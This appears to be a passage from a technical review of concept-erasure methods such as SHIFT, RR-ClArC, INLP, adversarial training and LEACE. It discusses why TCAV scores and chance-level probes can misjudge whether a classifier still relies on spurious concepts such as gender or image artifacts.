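All of these erasers need concept labels, and they work poorly when the concept and the task label coincide in the training data. Another option is a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a representation as a much longer list of numbers, only a few of which are non-zero for any input. Ideally, each number, or feature, responds to one thing a person can recognise. A developer can then look for features about gender and set them to zero.

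Marks and colleagues tried this in 2024 with a method called SHIFT. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. They identified the sparse features that most influenced the classifier, read text that activated them, and switched off those that seemed irrelevant to the profession. The edited classifier relied far less on gender when tested on female professors and male nurses, and retraining it after the edit helped further. LEACE could not have done this with the same training data, since gender and profession had identical labels. SHIFT relies on a person's judgement instead, so it can miss a feature whose link to gender isn't obvious from that text.

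Later results suggest that how a developer suppresses the features matters. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) tested two language models on five text datasets. Sparse features were more specific than ordinary neurons, but often responded to more than one concept. Of the 80 most active units for each of four parts of speech, about 38% were common to all four in the original model, compared with about 18% in a sparse autoencoder with 16,000 features.

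They then suppressed one concept at a time and compared the loss of accuracy on that concept with the loss on the others. Setting the most active units to zero worked better with sparse features than with ordinary neurons in only 19 of 40 comparisons. Partial suppression benefited much more from sparse features. One such method estimates the probability $\pi$ that a unit's current activation comes from the target concept and multiplies the activation by $1-\pi$. If an activation is three times as common with the target concept as with the only alternative, $\pi$ is 0.75 and a quarter of the activation remains. Sparse features did better in 38 of 40 comparisons with this method, and in all 40 with another form of partial suppression.

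This is only indirect evidence about SHIFT. Fereidouni and colleagues chose units by how active they were, while SHIFT uses a person's reading of each feature. Their tests also did not involve a spurious correlation. But the shared units show how switching off a feature for one concept can damage other concepts.

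## What does TCAV report after suppression training?

Researchers usually test concept erasure with probes. To test a classifier trained to ignore a concept, they more often compare its accuracy on clean and biased images and calculate its TCAV score. These two results often conflict. A classifier can regain much of its accuracy while its TCAV score stays high, and its TCAV score can be close to the neutral 0.5 while the concept still causes many of its errors.

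### Four artifacts and three networks

Dreyer and colleagues tested their method RR-ClArC, which penalizes a network's slope along a CAV, on VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0. They planted an artifact in one class in each of three image datasets and used an existing link between an artifact and a class in a fourth.

| Images | Task | Artifact | Where it appears in training |
|---|---|---|---|
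| Hand X-rays | Age group (5 groups) | Raised brightness | 20% of one age group |
| Skin lesions | Diagnosis (8 types) | Text message hidden in the lowest bits of the pixel values | 8% or 12.5% of melanomas |
| Everyday photographs | Object (1,000 classes) | Timestamp | Half of the "tench" pictures |
| Celebrity portraits | Blond hair or not | Collar | Naturally, mostly on people who are not blond |

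To strengthen the timestamp's influence, they also stamped 0.1% of the photographs from all classes and relabelled them "tench".

Dreyer and colleagues compared RR-ClArC with A-ClArC, P-ClArC and Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), an older penalty that works on pixels. The baseline was the same network trained for ten more passes through the data without correction. Every image in the biased test set contained the planted artifact, except that for the celebrity portraits the set consisted of the test images that showed a collar. They computed TCAV on images containing the artifact, using pattern-CAVs from the last convolutional layer.

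The measures mostly agree. RR-ClArC had the highest accuracy on biased images in all twelve combinations of network and dataset, with one tie. It had the TCAV score closest to 0.5 in ten combinations and the smallest average slope in eleven. The measures disagree in the skin-lesion results.

| Network | Correction | Clean accuracy (%) | Biased accuracy (%) | TCAV score | Average size of the sensitivity |
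|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | None | 76.2 | 34.9 | 0.84 | 3.68 |
| VGG-16 | RRR | 76.7 | 42.8 | 0.72 | 2.65 |
| VGG-16 | P-ClArC | 75.1 | 49.0 | 0.77 | 2.86 |
| VGG-16 | A-ClArC | 75.2 | 49.5 | 0.65 | 2.14 |
| VGG-16 | RR-ClArC | 74.3 | 57.0 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| ResNet-18 | None | 81.8 | 56.8 | 1.00 | 8.19 |
| ResNet-18 | RRR | 78.7 | 61.1 | 1.00 | 6.59 |
| ResNet-18 | P-ClArC | 60.8 | 59.9 | 1.00 | 8.75 |
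| ResNet-18 | A-ClArC | 77.1 | 65.0 | 0.98 | 1.83 |
| ResNet-18 | RR-ClArC | 78.5 | 71.2 | 0.76 | 0.11 |

The last column has an arbitrary scale, so its numbers are comparable only within one network.

With RR-ClArC, VGG-16 has an almost perfect TCAV score of 0.49, but it is still 17 points less accurate on biased images than on clean ones. ResNet-18 has a much worse score, 0.76, but its accuracy gap is only 7 points. A tester who ranked the two networks by TCAV would pick the network that the hidden message harms more.

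### Small slopes with a high score

RR-ClArC cut the average size of ResNet-18's slopes from 8.19 to 0.11, a factor of about 74, and accuracy on biased images rose by 14 points. The TCAV score was still 0.76, which would normally mean a consistent positive influence. It disagrees with accuracy mainly because TCAV counts the signs of the slopes, not their sizes, and most of the remaining slopes were positive. If the slopes had a mean of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.11, for example, about three quarters of them would be positive and their average size would be about 0.11, close to both reported figures. The difference between 0.76 and 0.5 would then reflect an average slope about 1% as large as the original.

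A-ClArC shows the same effect more starkly. It reduced ResNet-18's average slope by 78%, and the TCAV score moved from 1.00 to 0.98.

P-ClArC's TCAV score of 1.00 needs a different explanation. The method projects the concept out before the head and leaves the head unchanged, so the reported slope of 8.75 is presumably that of the old head, in a direction along which activations no longer vary between photographs. The score is therefore weak evidence that P-ClArC failed. The fall in its accuracy on clean images, from 81.8% to 60.8% on ResNet-18 and from 84.2% to 19.7% on EfficientNet-B0, is better evidence against it. On ResNet-18, this fall also brought clean and biased accuracy within a point of each other, so a small gap between them doesn't prove that a correction worked well.

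Klochkov and colleagues found a similar pattern when they applied Deep Concept Removal, which shrinks the CAV itself, to a gender bias. They trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish photographs of 1,255 professors from photographs of 1,357 primary school teachers, all in the UK and collected from an image search. A gender-recognition program estimated that about 16% of the professors were women and about 33% of the teachers were men, so gender was a useful clue to profession. These figures are rough because the program is known to be biased towards "male".

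The experiment covered three concepts, gender, youth and eyeglasses, using celebrity portraits as examples. After ordinary training, the classifier was most sensitive to gender, and a linear probe could detect gender with high accuracy. After Deep Concept Removal, the classifier was less sensitive to all three concepts and least sensitive to gender. A linear probe on the last layer could no longer detect gender better than chance, while probes for youth and eyeglasses lost only a little accuracy. Yet gender's TCAV score stayed near its maximum.

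A change in the scale of the activations could have shrunk all three sensitivities together, but it could not have moved gender from first place to last. The result is good evidence that the classifier's slope along the gender CAV fell relative to the other concepts, and that the TCAV score stayed high because the small slopes still had the same sign. It does not establish that the classifier ignores gender. Testing that would require showing the classifier pairs of photographs that differ only in gender and counting how often its answer changes.

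### Damage from the artifact itself

VGG-16's 17-point gap on skin lesions could mean that the network still uses the hidden message, or that the message distorts the image. Hiding the message overwrote the lowest three of the eight bits in each colour value, which shifts the value by at most 7 on a scale from 0 to 255. A person can hardly see the difference, but a network might respond to the faint stripes that the message creates.

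Results from the other networks show that lost information can't account for most of VGG-16's gap. ResNet-18 reached 71.2% after RR-ClArC with the same three-bit message, so the altered pictures still contain enough information for that accuracy. EfficientNet-B0, which had a milder two-bit message, fell only from 78.7% to 75.6%. Either VGG-16 still uses the message, perhaps along a direction that the CAV misses, or the pattern disturbs it unusually easily.

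A control network trained only on unaltered pictures would settle this. It could not have learned to link the message with melanoma, so any accuracy it lost on altered pictures would be due to damage. The comparison by Dreyer and colleagues does not include such a network. Looking at the type of error would also help, because a network that still uses the message should classify too many lesions as melanoma, while one that is only disturbed by it could make any kind of mistake.

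On the hand X-rays, damage seems negligible. After RR-ClArC, VGG-16 was 78.8% accurate on normal images and 77.7% on brightened ones. EfficientNet-B0 still dropped from 77.6% on normal images to 70.3% on brightened ones, although its TCAV score of 0.53 was reassuring. The results on the celebrity portraits are harder to interpret because the clean and biased test sets show different people, which may explain part of any gap between them.

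### Equal accuracy, different scores

With the timestamps, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC both raised VGG-16's accuracy on biased photographs from 43.5% to 62.6%. They also shrank the average slope from 1.07 to almost the same size, 0.30 for P-ClArC and 0.33 for RR-ClArC. Their TCAV scores, 0.37 and 0.49, differ because these small slopes have a different mix of signs, although the usual reading would be that P-ClArC left a consistent negative influence and RR-ClArC left none.

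Dreyer and colleagues also measured how much each decision depended on the timestamp's pixels, using layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a network's output score among the input pixels. The timestamp received 19.6% of the relevance in the uncorrected network, 15.9% after P-ClArC and 8.7% after RR-ClArC. P-ClArC may therefore have left more of the timestamp's influence in place than RR-ClArC did, although accuracy on the biased photographs doesn't support that.

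A low relevance share can also be misleading. After RRR, the timestamp had the smallest share of relevance, 6.8%, as expected from a method that penalises the network's dependence on those pixels. The TCAV score was 0.55, close to neutral. Yet accuracy on biased photographs was only 49.6%, 13 points below the other two methods. All three were tested on the same pictures, so damage from the timestamp can't explain the difference, and the RRR network probably still depended on the timestamp to some extent. TCAV had little room to show an improvement, because even the *uncorrected* network scored only 0.63, although adding a timestamp lowered its accuracy by 25 points.

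### Medical images and heart signals

Pahde and colleagues (2025) planted artifacts in four kinds of medical data used to train classifiers. They put a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, around the lesion in 20% of the melanoma images in a skin-lesion collection. They added a timestamp to 10% of the endoscopy images that showed disease, and brightened 10% of the chest X-rays that showed an enlarged heart. The fourth dataset contained ten-second electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity from 12 leads. In half of those from patients with a thickened left heart chamber, they replaced the first second of one lead with a constant high value.

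They reported the distance of the TCAV score from neutral:

$$\Delta\mathrm{TCAV}=|\mathrm{TCAV}-0.5|$$

Zero is the best value and 0.5 the worst. Like TCAV itself, the measure ignores the size of the slopes.

This distance was almost useless on the heart recordings. When every test recording contained the constant signal, the uncorrected network diagnosed a thickened chamber in 43% of the patients who did not have one, compared with 0% on clean recordings.

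| Correction | False alarms on biased recordings | Relevance of the first second | Distance of TCAV from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 48% | 0.06 |
| RRR | 32% | 57% | 0.06 |
| RR-ClArC | 9% | 26% | 0.09 |
| P-ClArC | 2% | 28% | 0.10 |

RR-ClArC and P-ClArC removed most of the false alarms and roughly halved the relevance of the altered second, but the TCAV distance got slightly worse. The distance was only 0.06 before suppression, so TCAV had already missed a strong dependence, and vanishing slopes cannot fully explain the result. Slopes with opposite signs may have cancelled in the count, or the CAV may have poorly matched how the network used the signal.

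The false alarms are informative because they show the direction of the errors. P-ClArC's 2% rate shows that the altered recordings need not cause many false alarms, so RR-ClArC's 9% suggests that some dependence on the alteration remains. The relevance figures are compatible with that, since the first second makes up 10% of the recording but still received 26% of the relevance. However, that second also contains real heartbeats on the other leads, so its proper share is unknown. Overall accuracy is almost uninformative here. It rose only from 94% before correction to 96% after, but a small change is expected if accuracy is averaged over all 23 conditions in the dataset, because a 43% false alarm rate for one condition lowers such an average by only about 2 points.

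On the endoscopy pictures, TCAV ranked two corrections of VGG-16 in the wrong order. RRR raised accuracy on pictures with a timestamp from 67% to 96%, one point below its accuracy on clean pictures, and cut the timestamp's relevance from 26% to 6%. Yet its TCAV distance only fell from 0.34 to 0.30. P-ClArC reached only 88% on pictures with a timestamp and lowered clean accuracy from 97% to 78%, but it had the better TCAV distance, 0.05. RRR's high distance is probably another result of counting the signs of the slopes, but this can't be confirmed without their sizes.

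For the black circle, the measures disagreed in the opposite direction. After RR-ClArC, a ResNet-50 had a TCAV distance of 0.00, but was 76% accurate on biased skin pictures and 86% accurate on clean ones. The circle still received 42% of the relevance, down from 55%. The accuracy gap could mean that the model still depended on the circle, but VGG-16 had a similar gap after RRR (73% and 82%) with only 5% of its relevance on the circle. Part of both gaps may therefore come from the circle covering the edges of the picture or making it look unfamiliar.

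### Zero slope without recovery

The clearest evidence of remaining dependence on the concept comes from a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and relates them to one another. For this network, Pahde and colleagues reported the size of the sensitivity instead of the TCAV distance, so the result does not depend on counting signs.

| | Skin lesions (circle) | Endoscopy (timestamp) | Chest X-rays (brightness) |
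|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, before and after RR-ClArC | 81%, 81% | 93%, 93% | 80%, 80% |
| Biased accuracy before | 27% | 42% | 25% |
| Biased accuracy after RR-ClArC | 31% | 42% | 31% |
| Biased accuracy after RRR | 59% | 54% | not tested |
| Sensitivity before | 1.47 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Sensitivity after RR-ClArC | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

RR-ClArC satisfied its penalty but hardly changed the answers on biased images. Damage to the images from the artifacts doesn't plausibly explain this, because RRR did much better on the same skin pictures, and VGG-16 reached 82% on the brightened chest X-rays after RR-ClArC. Before correction, the transformer diagnosed an enlarged heart in 97% of the brightened X-rays that did not show one. Its accuracy on this yes-or-no question was still 31% after correction, so it probably kept making the same error in most cases.

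The likely reason is that the artifact reached the output along directions other than the CAV. Pahde and colleagues took this network's CAVs from its last layer, which leaves little of the network for the correction to change. The penalty was also unusually easy to satisfy. Its best weights were between 10 and 50 on the transformer, compared with a billion or more on the convolutional networks for the same image collections. If such a small weight is enough to flatten the network's slope along one direction, the network may not have been relying much on that direction.

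P-ClArC did no better, with 30%, 43% and 32% on the three biased test sets. It removes the same direction from the representation, so its failure fits the same explanation.

### Scores below 0.5 after Concept Distillation

Gupta and colleagues reported TCAV scores before and after Concept Distillation, which penalises the angle between the gradient and a CAV taken from a teacher network. They treated lower scores as better. The accuracies here are for test images that reverse or scramble the link from training, and were obtained without the optional pixel penalty.

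| Task | Concept | TCAV before | TCAV after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Colour | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.1% | 41.8% |
| Digits with a grey patch | Patch | 0.57 | 0.45 | 52.8% | 98.6% |
| Textured digits | Texture | 0.68 | 0.43 | 11.2% | 48.8% |
| Men and women | Age | 0.78 | 0.13 | 56.9% | 63.0% |

If 0.5 is neutral, a lower score is better only until it reaches 0.5. On this reading, the concept's influence became less consistent for patches and textures but more consistent, with the opposite sign, for colour and age. Gupta and colleagues define sensitivity by the slope of the loss instead of the class score, which reverses the meaning of a positive sign but leaves the neutral point at 0.5.

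The starting score can be misleading. In the coloured-digit experiment, the uncorrected network relied almost completely on colour, yet its score was 0.52. The concept dataset may be responsible. It contrasted patches of many colours with white shapes on black, so its CAV represented "coloured" in general. Every training digit was coloured, so being coloured didn't help distinguish one digit from another. The network relied on the specific colour, which a CAV for colour in general can easily miss.

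For the grey patches, the TCAV score and accuracy both suggest that little influence remains, but the score moved only from 0.57 to 0.45 while accuracy rose by 46 points. For the faces, the score of 0.13 is ambiguous. The network may have overcorrected for age, or its slopes may have become tiny and mostly negative. Accuracy of 63% on a two-way choice suggests that much of the original problem remained, though the network may also never have learned better clues. The score is not enough to distinguish between these explanations without the size of the slopes.

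The results of these tests also depend on when the tester computes the CAV, because the concept's direction can move during Concept Distillation. In one run on the coloured digits, the penalty fell from 106 to 9.5 over the first 200 steps, then jumped to 20.6 when Gupta and colleagues recomputed the CAV. The old CAV had understated the remaining alignment by more than half. RR-ClArC's frozen layers prevent this drift, but as a result Dreyer and colleagues tested their networks along the same direction that training had penalised. A good score therefore mainly confirms that training reduced the penalty.

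### Why 0.5 is ambiguous after suppression

Suppression training makes slopes small, but nothing in RR-ClArC's squared penalty encourages an equal number of positive and negative slopes, which is what a TCAV score of 0.5 requires. A well-suppressed network can therefore have any score, and a score of 0.5 can come from a network that is not suppressed at all:

| Slopes on 100 images | TCAV score | Average size |
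|---|---|---|
| All +0.01 | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| 50 at +0.01 and 50 at −0.01 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 50 at +8 and 50 at −8 | 0.5 | 8 |

In the bottom row, the concept strongly affects every image, but in opposite directions for different images. This can happen if a collar counts as evidence against blond hair in some portraits and for it in others.

More test images would not remove the ambiguity. Dreyer and colleagues report a TCAV score of 48.8% for VGG-16 on skin lesions, with a standard error of 0.1 points. That error accounts only for the choice of test images. The slopes are so small that a slightly different CAV or another training run could also change their signs.

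EfficientNet-B0 on the celebrity portraits is a real example. RRR had a TCAV score of exactly 0.50, but its average slope was still 1.09, about three quarters of the original 1.47. RR-ClArC's score of 0.43 looks slightly worse, but its average slope rounds to 0.00. Accuracy on people with collars was 75.6% for RRR and 77.6% for RR-ClArC, too close to separate the two methods given standard errors of nearly 3 points. Although the RR-ClArC network had no measurable slope along the CAV, the collar's pixels received 21.3% of its relevance, compared with 14.3% for RRR. This suggests that the collar could still influence the RR-ClArC network's answers along some other direction.

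## Does a probe at chance level show that the concept is gone?

A probe at chance level shows only that one kind of probe, trained on one dataset, could not detect the concept. Another probe may still detect it, and a classifier can depend on a concept that no probe detects in the test data. A probe above chance does not prove that the concept remains, either, because it may be detecting something that only correlates with the concept.

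### A beaten adversary and a fresh probe

Adversarial training has a built-in probe, the adversary, and developers are tempted to stop when its accuracy falls to chance. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested whether that is safe. They trained small language networks on tweets to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. The concepts to remove were the tweet author's race, gender and age, with race labels estimated from wording and location. Each dataset had at least 160,000 training tweets, balanced so that guessing was right half the time for both the task and the concept.

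The adversary's accuracy soon fell to about 50% and stayed there. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new probe on its representations, using the adversary's architecture and the same tweets. In the sentiment network, the adversary predicted race with 49.0% accuracy and the new probe with 56.0%.

| Task and concept | Fresh probe, ordinary training | Fresh probe, adversarial training | Task accuracy, ordinary and adversarial |
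|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

For gender and age, adversarial training removed only about a fifth of the probe's advantage over guessing, although the adversary itself was at chance.

Elazar and Goldberg ruled out overfitting, in which the network would have removed the concept only from its representations of the training tweets. When they trained and tested fresh probes within those tweets, accuracy was still between 58.1% and 64.3%. They called the gap surprising and did not fully explain it. It probably arises partly because the adversary has to follow a network that keeps changing, while a fresh probe trains on a fixed one. Rare words, whose embeddings are updated less often in training, also seem to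 contribute, since they were more common in tweets whose author's race the probes consistently predicted.

Stronger adversaries helped somewhat. With five adversaries at once, the fresh probe's accuracy on race in the sentiment network fell to 54.8%, but with ten the network could not learn the task. No setting worked best in every case, and none removed the leak completely. The adversary's own accuracy therefore can't be used to test whether the suppression worked.

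### Word vectors without a gender direction

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found a similar problem in word vectors that other researchers had "debiased". One set came from a 2016 method that computes a gender direction from pairs such as "he" and "she", then removes it from every word that is not gendered by definition. The other came from a 2018 method that concentrates gender in a single coordinate during training, so that users can drop it. Both methods greatly reduced the usual measure of bias, which is how far a word lies along the direction from "she" to "he".

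Gonen and Goldberg took the words most strongly associated with one gender before debiasing and tried to recover which gender each had been associated with. They used a clustering algorithm to split 1,000 words into two groups without gender labels. They also trained a nonlinear SVM on 1,000 words and used it to predict the gender association of 4,000 others.

| Word vectors | Clustering, before and after debiasing | Nonlinear SVM, before and after debiasing |
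|---|---|---|
| Gender direction deleted | 99.9%, 92.5% | 98.3%, 88.9% |
| Gender gathered in one coordinate | 100%, 85.6% | 98.7%, 96.5% |

Deleting one direction leaves most distances between words almost unchanged. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A program that screens job applications could learn to score one such group of words higher than another without using the deleted direction.

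Some of the recovered gender information is part of what the words mean. The most strongly female-leaning words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and any useful vector for these words would have some link to women. The experiment shows that the information survived debiasing, but not how much of it a developer should remove.

### Why a probe learns the wrong features

In these two experiments, the tests missed a concept. Probes can also fail by learning features of the task instead of the concept, which harms any suppression method that relies on them. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even under conditions that should make probing easy.

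Suppose that a representation has two numbers. The first, $m$, depends only on a person's profession, and the second, $p$, depends only on gender and is positive for men. The sign of $p$ alone identifies gender perfectly, so a gender probe has no need for $m$. But a linear SVM also maximises its margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. (Logistic regression approaches the same boundary on separable data if it trains for long enough.)

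| Person | $m$ | $p$ | Distance to the boundary, probe $p$ | Distance to the boundary, probe $(m+p)/\sqrt2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male professor | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Female nurse | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Male nurse | −1 | 3 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Female professor | 1 | −3 | 3 | 1.41 |

Both probes are 100% accurate, but the slanted one has the larger margin, so the SVM learns it and gives profession as much weight as gender. Kumar and colleagues prove that this slant appears whenever the task features correctly separate the concept among the examples nearest to the clean probe's boundary. Here those examples are the male professor and the female nurse, who both fit the stereotype. The number of people of each kind makes no difference.

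INLP now deletes the slanted direction, which turns $(m,p)$ into

$$\left(\frac{m-p}{2},\ \frac{p-m}{2}\right)$$

A profession classifier that used only the first number and ignored gender before the deletion now has the score $(m-p)/2$. A male professor with $m=1$ and $p=3$ scores −1, so the classifier labels him a nurse. A female professor with $m=1$ and $p=-3$ scores 2 and keeps the right label, so one round of INLP has made a fair classifier unfair. Later rounds cannot undo the mixing, because a projection destroys the information it removes. Kumar and colleagues also show that each further round normally shrinks the representation, and that enough rounds can reduce it to zero.

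The pattern-CAV, the difference between the group averages, avoids the slant in this example if all four kinds of people are equally common, but not if profession and gender are correlated. When 80% of the men are professors and 80% of the women are nurses, the difference is $(1.2, 2.8)$, which is 23° away from the gender direction.

### Two encoders with the same probe accuracy

In Kumar and colleagues' analysis of adversarial training, an encoder combines the features into a single number $s$, which the profession classifier and the gender adversary both take as input. A clean encoder uses only $m$. Kumar and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, there is another encoder that also uses $p$ and gives the profession classifier a larger margin, but leaves the adversary with exactly the same accuracy, so that accuracy can't distinguish the two encoders.

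A different group of people shows how this can happen:

| Person | $m$ | $p$ | Clean encoder, $s=m$ | Unclean encoder, $s=(m+p)/\sqrt2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male professor | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Female nurse | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.41 |
| Female professor | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Male nurse | −3 | 1 | −3 | −1.41 |

With either encoder, the sign of $s$ gives the right profession for everyone. The adversary in the theorem predicts from the sign of $s$ times a weight, so it also gives the same answers with both encoders. If the four kinds of people are equally common, half of those answers are right. Training for a large margin on profession favours the unclean encoder. Under further assumptions about how strongly gender and profession are linked, the full adversarial objective favours it too.

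In this example, no probe, however powerful, can beat guessing, because the unclean encoder gives men and women the same values, 1.41 and −1.41, equally often. But the encoder still uses gender. If we change the male professor's $p$ from 1 to −1 and leave $m$ alone, his score falls from 1.41 to 0, which is on the decision boundary. A probe can't detect this because the women professors in the data have stronger evidence of their profession, which cancels the effect of their gender. To find the dependence, we have to change the concept and observe the output.

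### The floor under a probe's accuracy

Correlation between the concept and the task label also limits how low a probe's accuracy can go. Let $\kappa$ be the share of examples in which the two labels match, for instance professors who are men and nurses who are women. If a representation supports a perfect profession classifier, a gender probe can reach accuracy $\kappa$ by predicting gender from profession, even if the representation holds nothing else about gender.

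If the classifier is wrong in a share $e$ of cases, and its errors are unrelated to gender, copying its answers gives a gender accuracy of

$$(1-e)\,\kappa+e\,(1-\kappa)$$

With $\kappa=0.8$, the floor is 80% if the classifier makes no errors and 74% if its error rate is 10%. To reduce every probe's accuracy to 50% on such data, a developer has to lower the classifier's task accuracy or make its errors depend on gender.

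A probe at the floor also does not show whether the representation contains the concept's own features or only those of the task. Kumar and colleagues demonstrated this with classifiers trained on examples that all had the same value of the concept, so learning it could not help predict the label. When the probe's data had no correlation between concept and label, it scored about 50%, as it should. Its accuracy rose with $\kappa$, however, so probing on correlated data wrongly suggested that the representation contained the concept.

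This floor does not explain the leak that Elazar and Goldberg found, because they trained and tested the fresh probes on balanced tweets, even in experiments where they skewed the network's training data. Balancing the probe's data removes the floor but does not expose the unclean encoder above.

### Giving a suppression method a clean classifier

Kumar and colleagues based a practical check on their argument. A developer builds a clean classifier, one that does not use the concept, and applies the suppression method to it. If the method is sound, the resulting classifier should not use the concept either. The researchers usually built the clean classifier by training on examples with a single value of the concept, such as sentences without negation words.

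They tested INLP and adversarial training on four text datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Concept |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence contradict another? | Negation words |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does a tweet mention another user? | Author's gender |
| Twitter-AAE | Is a tweet positive or negative? | Author's race |
| Synthetic-Text | Does a text contain a number word? | Length of the text |

The real datasets used RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, and the researchers varied $\kappa$ in each dataset.

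INLP failed the check. On the synthetic texts, the clean classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance at every level of correlation, and it fell faster when the correlation was higher. On MultiNLI, accuracy also fell to chance unless $\kappa$ was 0.5, which means no correlation. On the two tweet datasets, accuracy fell below 60% when there was a correlation. Retraining the classifier's last layer after every round reduced the damage, but accuracy still fell by more than 20% at high correlations.

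Even if a developer stops INLP as soon as task accuracy starts to fall, the resulting classifier can look accurate and rely on the concept more than the original did. On the synthetic texts with $\kappa=0.8$, accuracy started to fall in the seventh round. By then, changing the length of a text changed the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had in the original classifier.

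These results also weaken some conclusions from amnesic probing, which relies on INLP, because accuracy collapsed here even in classifiers that did not use the concept. A finding that accuracy stayed the same, as with phrase boundaries in BERT, is less likely to be wrong for this reason.

### The spuriousness score

In the synthetic texts, the researchers could change the concept and measure the effect directly. For real text they needed another measure. They divided the test examples into a majority, where concept and label match the usual pattern, and a minority $S_{\min}$, where they do not. A classifier that relies on the concept should do badly on the minority. The spuriousness score of a classifier $f$ compares its accuracy there with that of a clean classifier:

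$$\psi(f)=\left|\,1-\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_f(S_{\min})}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}(S_{\min})}\,\right|$$

If the clean classifier gets 80% of the minority right and $f$ gets 60%, the score is 0.25. A score of zero means $f$ does as well as the clean classifier. On the synthetic texts, the score's correlation with the direct measure was 0.83 with 10% of the labels flipped at random and 0.95 with 30% flipped.

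The score does not separate reliance on the concept from general damage. A classifier that ignores its input and guesses would get 50% of the minority right and score 0.375, even though it does not use the concept. A tester should therefore also check accuracy on the majority, because general damage lowers accuracy on both groups, while reliance on the concept widens the gap between them.

Adversarial training reduced the score on MultiNLI but left it well above zero. It made no significant difference on the tweets. Kumar and colleagues tried a range of adversary strengths, and none brought the score to zero.

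They also started adversarial training from clean classifiers, and the scores rose on both MultiNLI and the synthetic texts. The training data for this stage contained the correlation, so some of the increase could come from the data instead of the adversary. This is quite possible on MultiNLI, where ordinary training on correlated data gave an even higher score, but unlikely on the synthetic texts, where ordinary training gave a score of zero. Adversarial training did not always do harm, though, since without random label noise it also scored zero on the synthetic texts.

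### Does a recoverable concept matter?

Elazar and Goldberg considered adversarial training a failure whenever a fresh probe could recover the concept. Kumar and colleagues reply that this may be wrong, because a classifier can encode a concept without using it. A probe accuracy of 56% for race shows that erasure failed, but it is only weak evidence about whether the classifier's output depends on race. Elazar and Goldberg also argued that such classifiers probably do condition on demographic traits, but the probe results are not enough to establish that.

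The theorems of Kumar and colleagues assume that the features are frozen and disentangled, so that some depend only on the concept and others only on the task. They also assume linear classifiers trained for the largest margin, and features that separate the labels perfectly. Disentangled features should make suppression easier, so failure under these conditions is informative, but real networks rarely satisfy them and the proofs don't show how often the problem occurs in practice. The same failures occur in their experiments, which drop these assumptions but cover only INLP and adversarial training. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that other methods based on probes will fail in similar ways.

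### Concepts that reappear once the label is known

In November 2026, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* described another way for a concept to escape a probe. An embedding can be independent of the concept and still reveal it to someone who knows the task label. This is conditional leakage, and two bits are enough to produce it. Let the task label $y$ and the concept $t$ each be 0 or 1, like two fair coin tosses, and let the erased embedding $z$ be 1 when they differ:

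| $y$ | $t$ | $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Half the examples with $z=0$ have the concept, and so do half of those with $z=1$, so no probe that uses only $z$ can do better than 50%. But someone who also knows $y$ can recover the concept every time. If $y=0$, then $t=z$, and if $y=1$, then $t=1-z$.

Nobody would want this particular embedding, since on its own it says nothing about the task either. The problem becomes unavoidable for useful embeddings when the concept and the label are correlated. Suppose again that 80% of men and 20% of women are professors, and that a classifier reads an erased embedding that is independent of gender. Let it answer "professor" for a share $h_1$ of professors and a share $h_0$ of nurses, with no difference between men and women in the same profession. The share of men it calls professors, minus the share of women,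 is then

$$(0.8h_1+0.2h_0)-(0.2h_1+0.8h_0)=0.6\,(h_1-h_0)$$

Independence requires this to be zero, so $h_1=h_0$ and the classifier can't tell professors from nurses. A classifier that satisfies independence and can still tell them apart must treat men and women differently *within* at least one profession. Perfectly erasing a correlated concept therefore guarantees conditional leakage in any embedding that is still useful for the task. The same argument, applied to average scores, covers LEACE and linear classifiers.

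### Chest tubes and collapsed lungs

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* tests this on 19,237 chest X-rays. The task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept is the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. Of the 1,423 X-rays with a tube, 1,253 also show a collapsed lung. The researchers applied LEACE to embeddings from several models, including RAD-DINO, which was pretrained on chest X-rays.

They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with the target scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. They also tested their own variant, task-conditional LEACE, which removes linearly decodable information about the tube separately for patients with and without a collapsed lung.

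| AUROC | Original embeddings | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a tube from the embedding alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Detecting a tube among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Detecting a collapsed lung with a linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |

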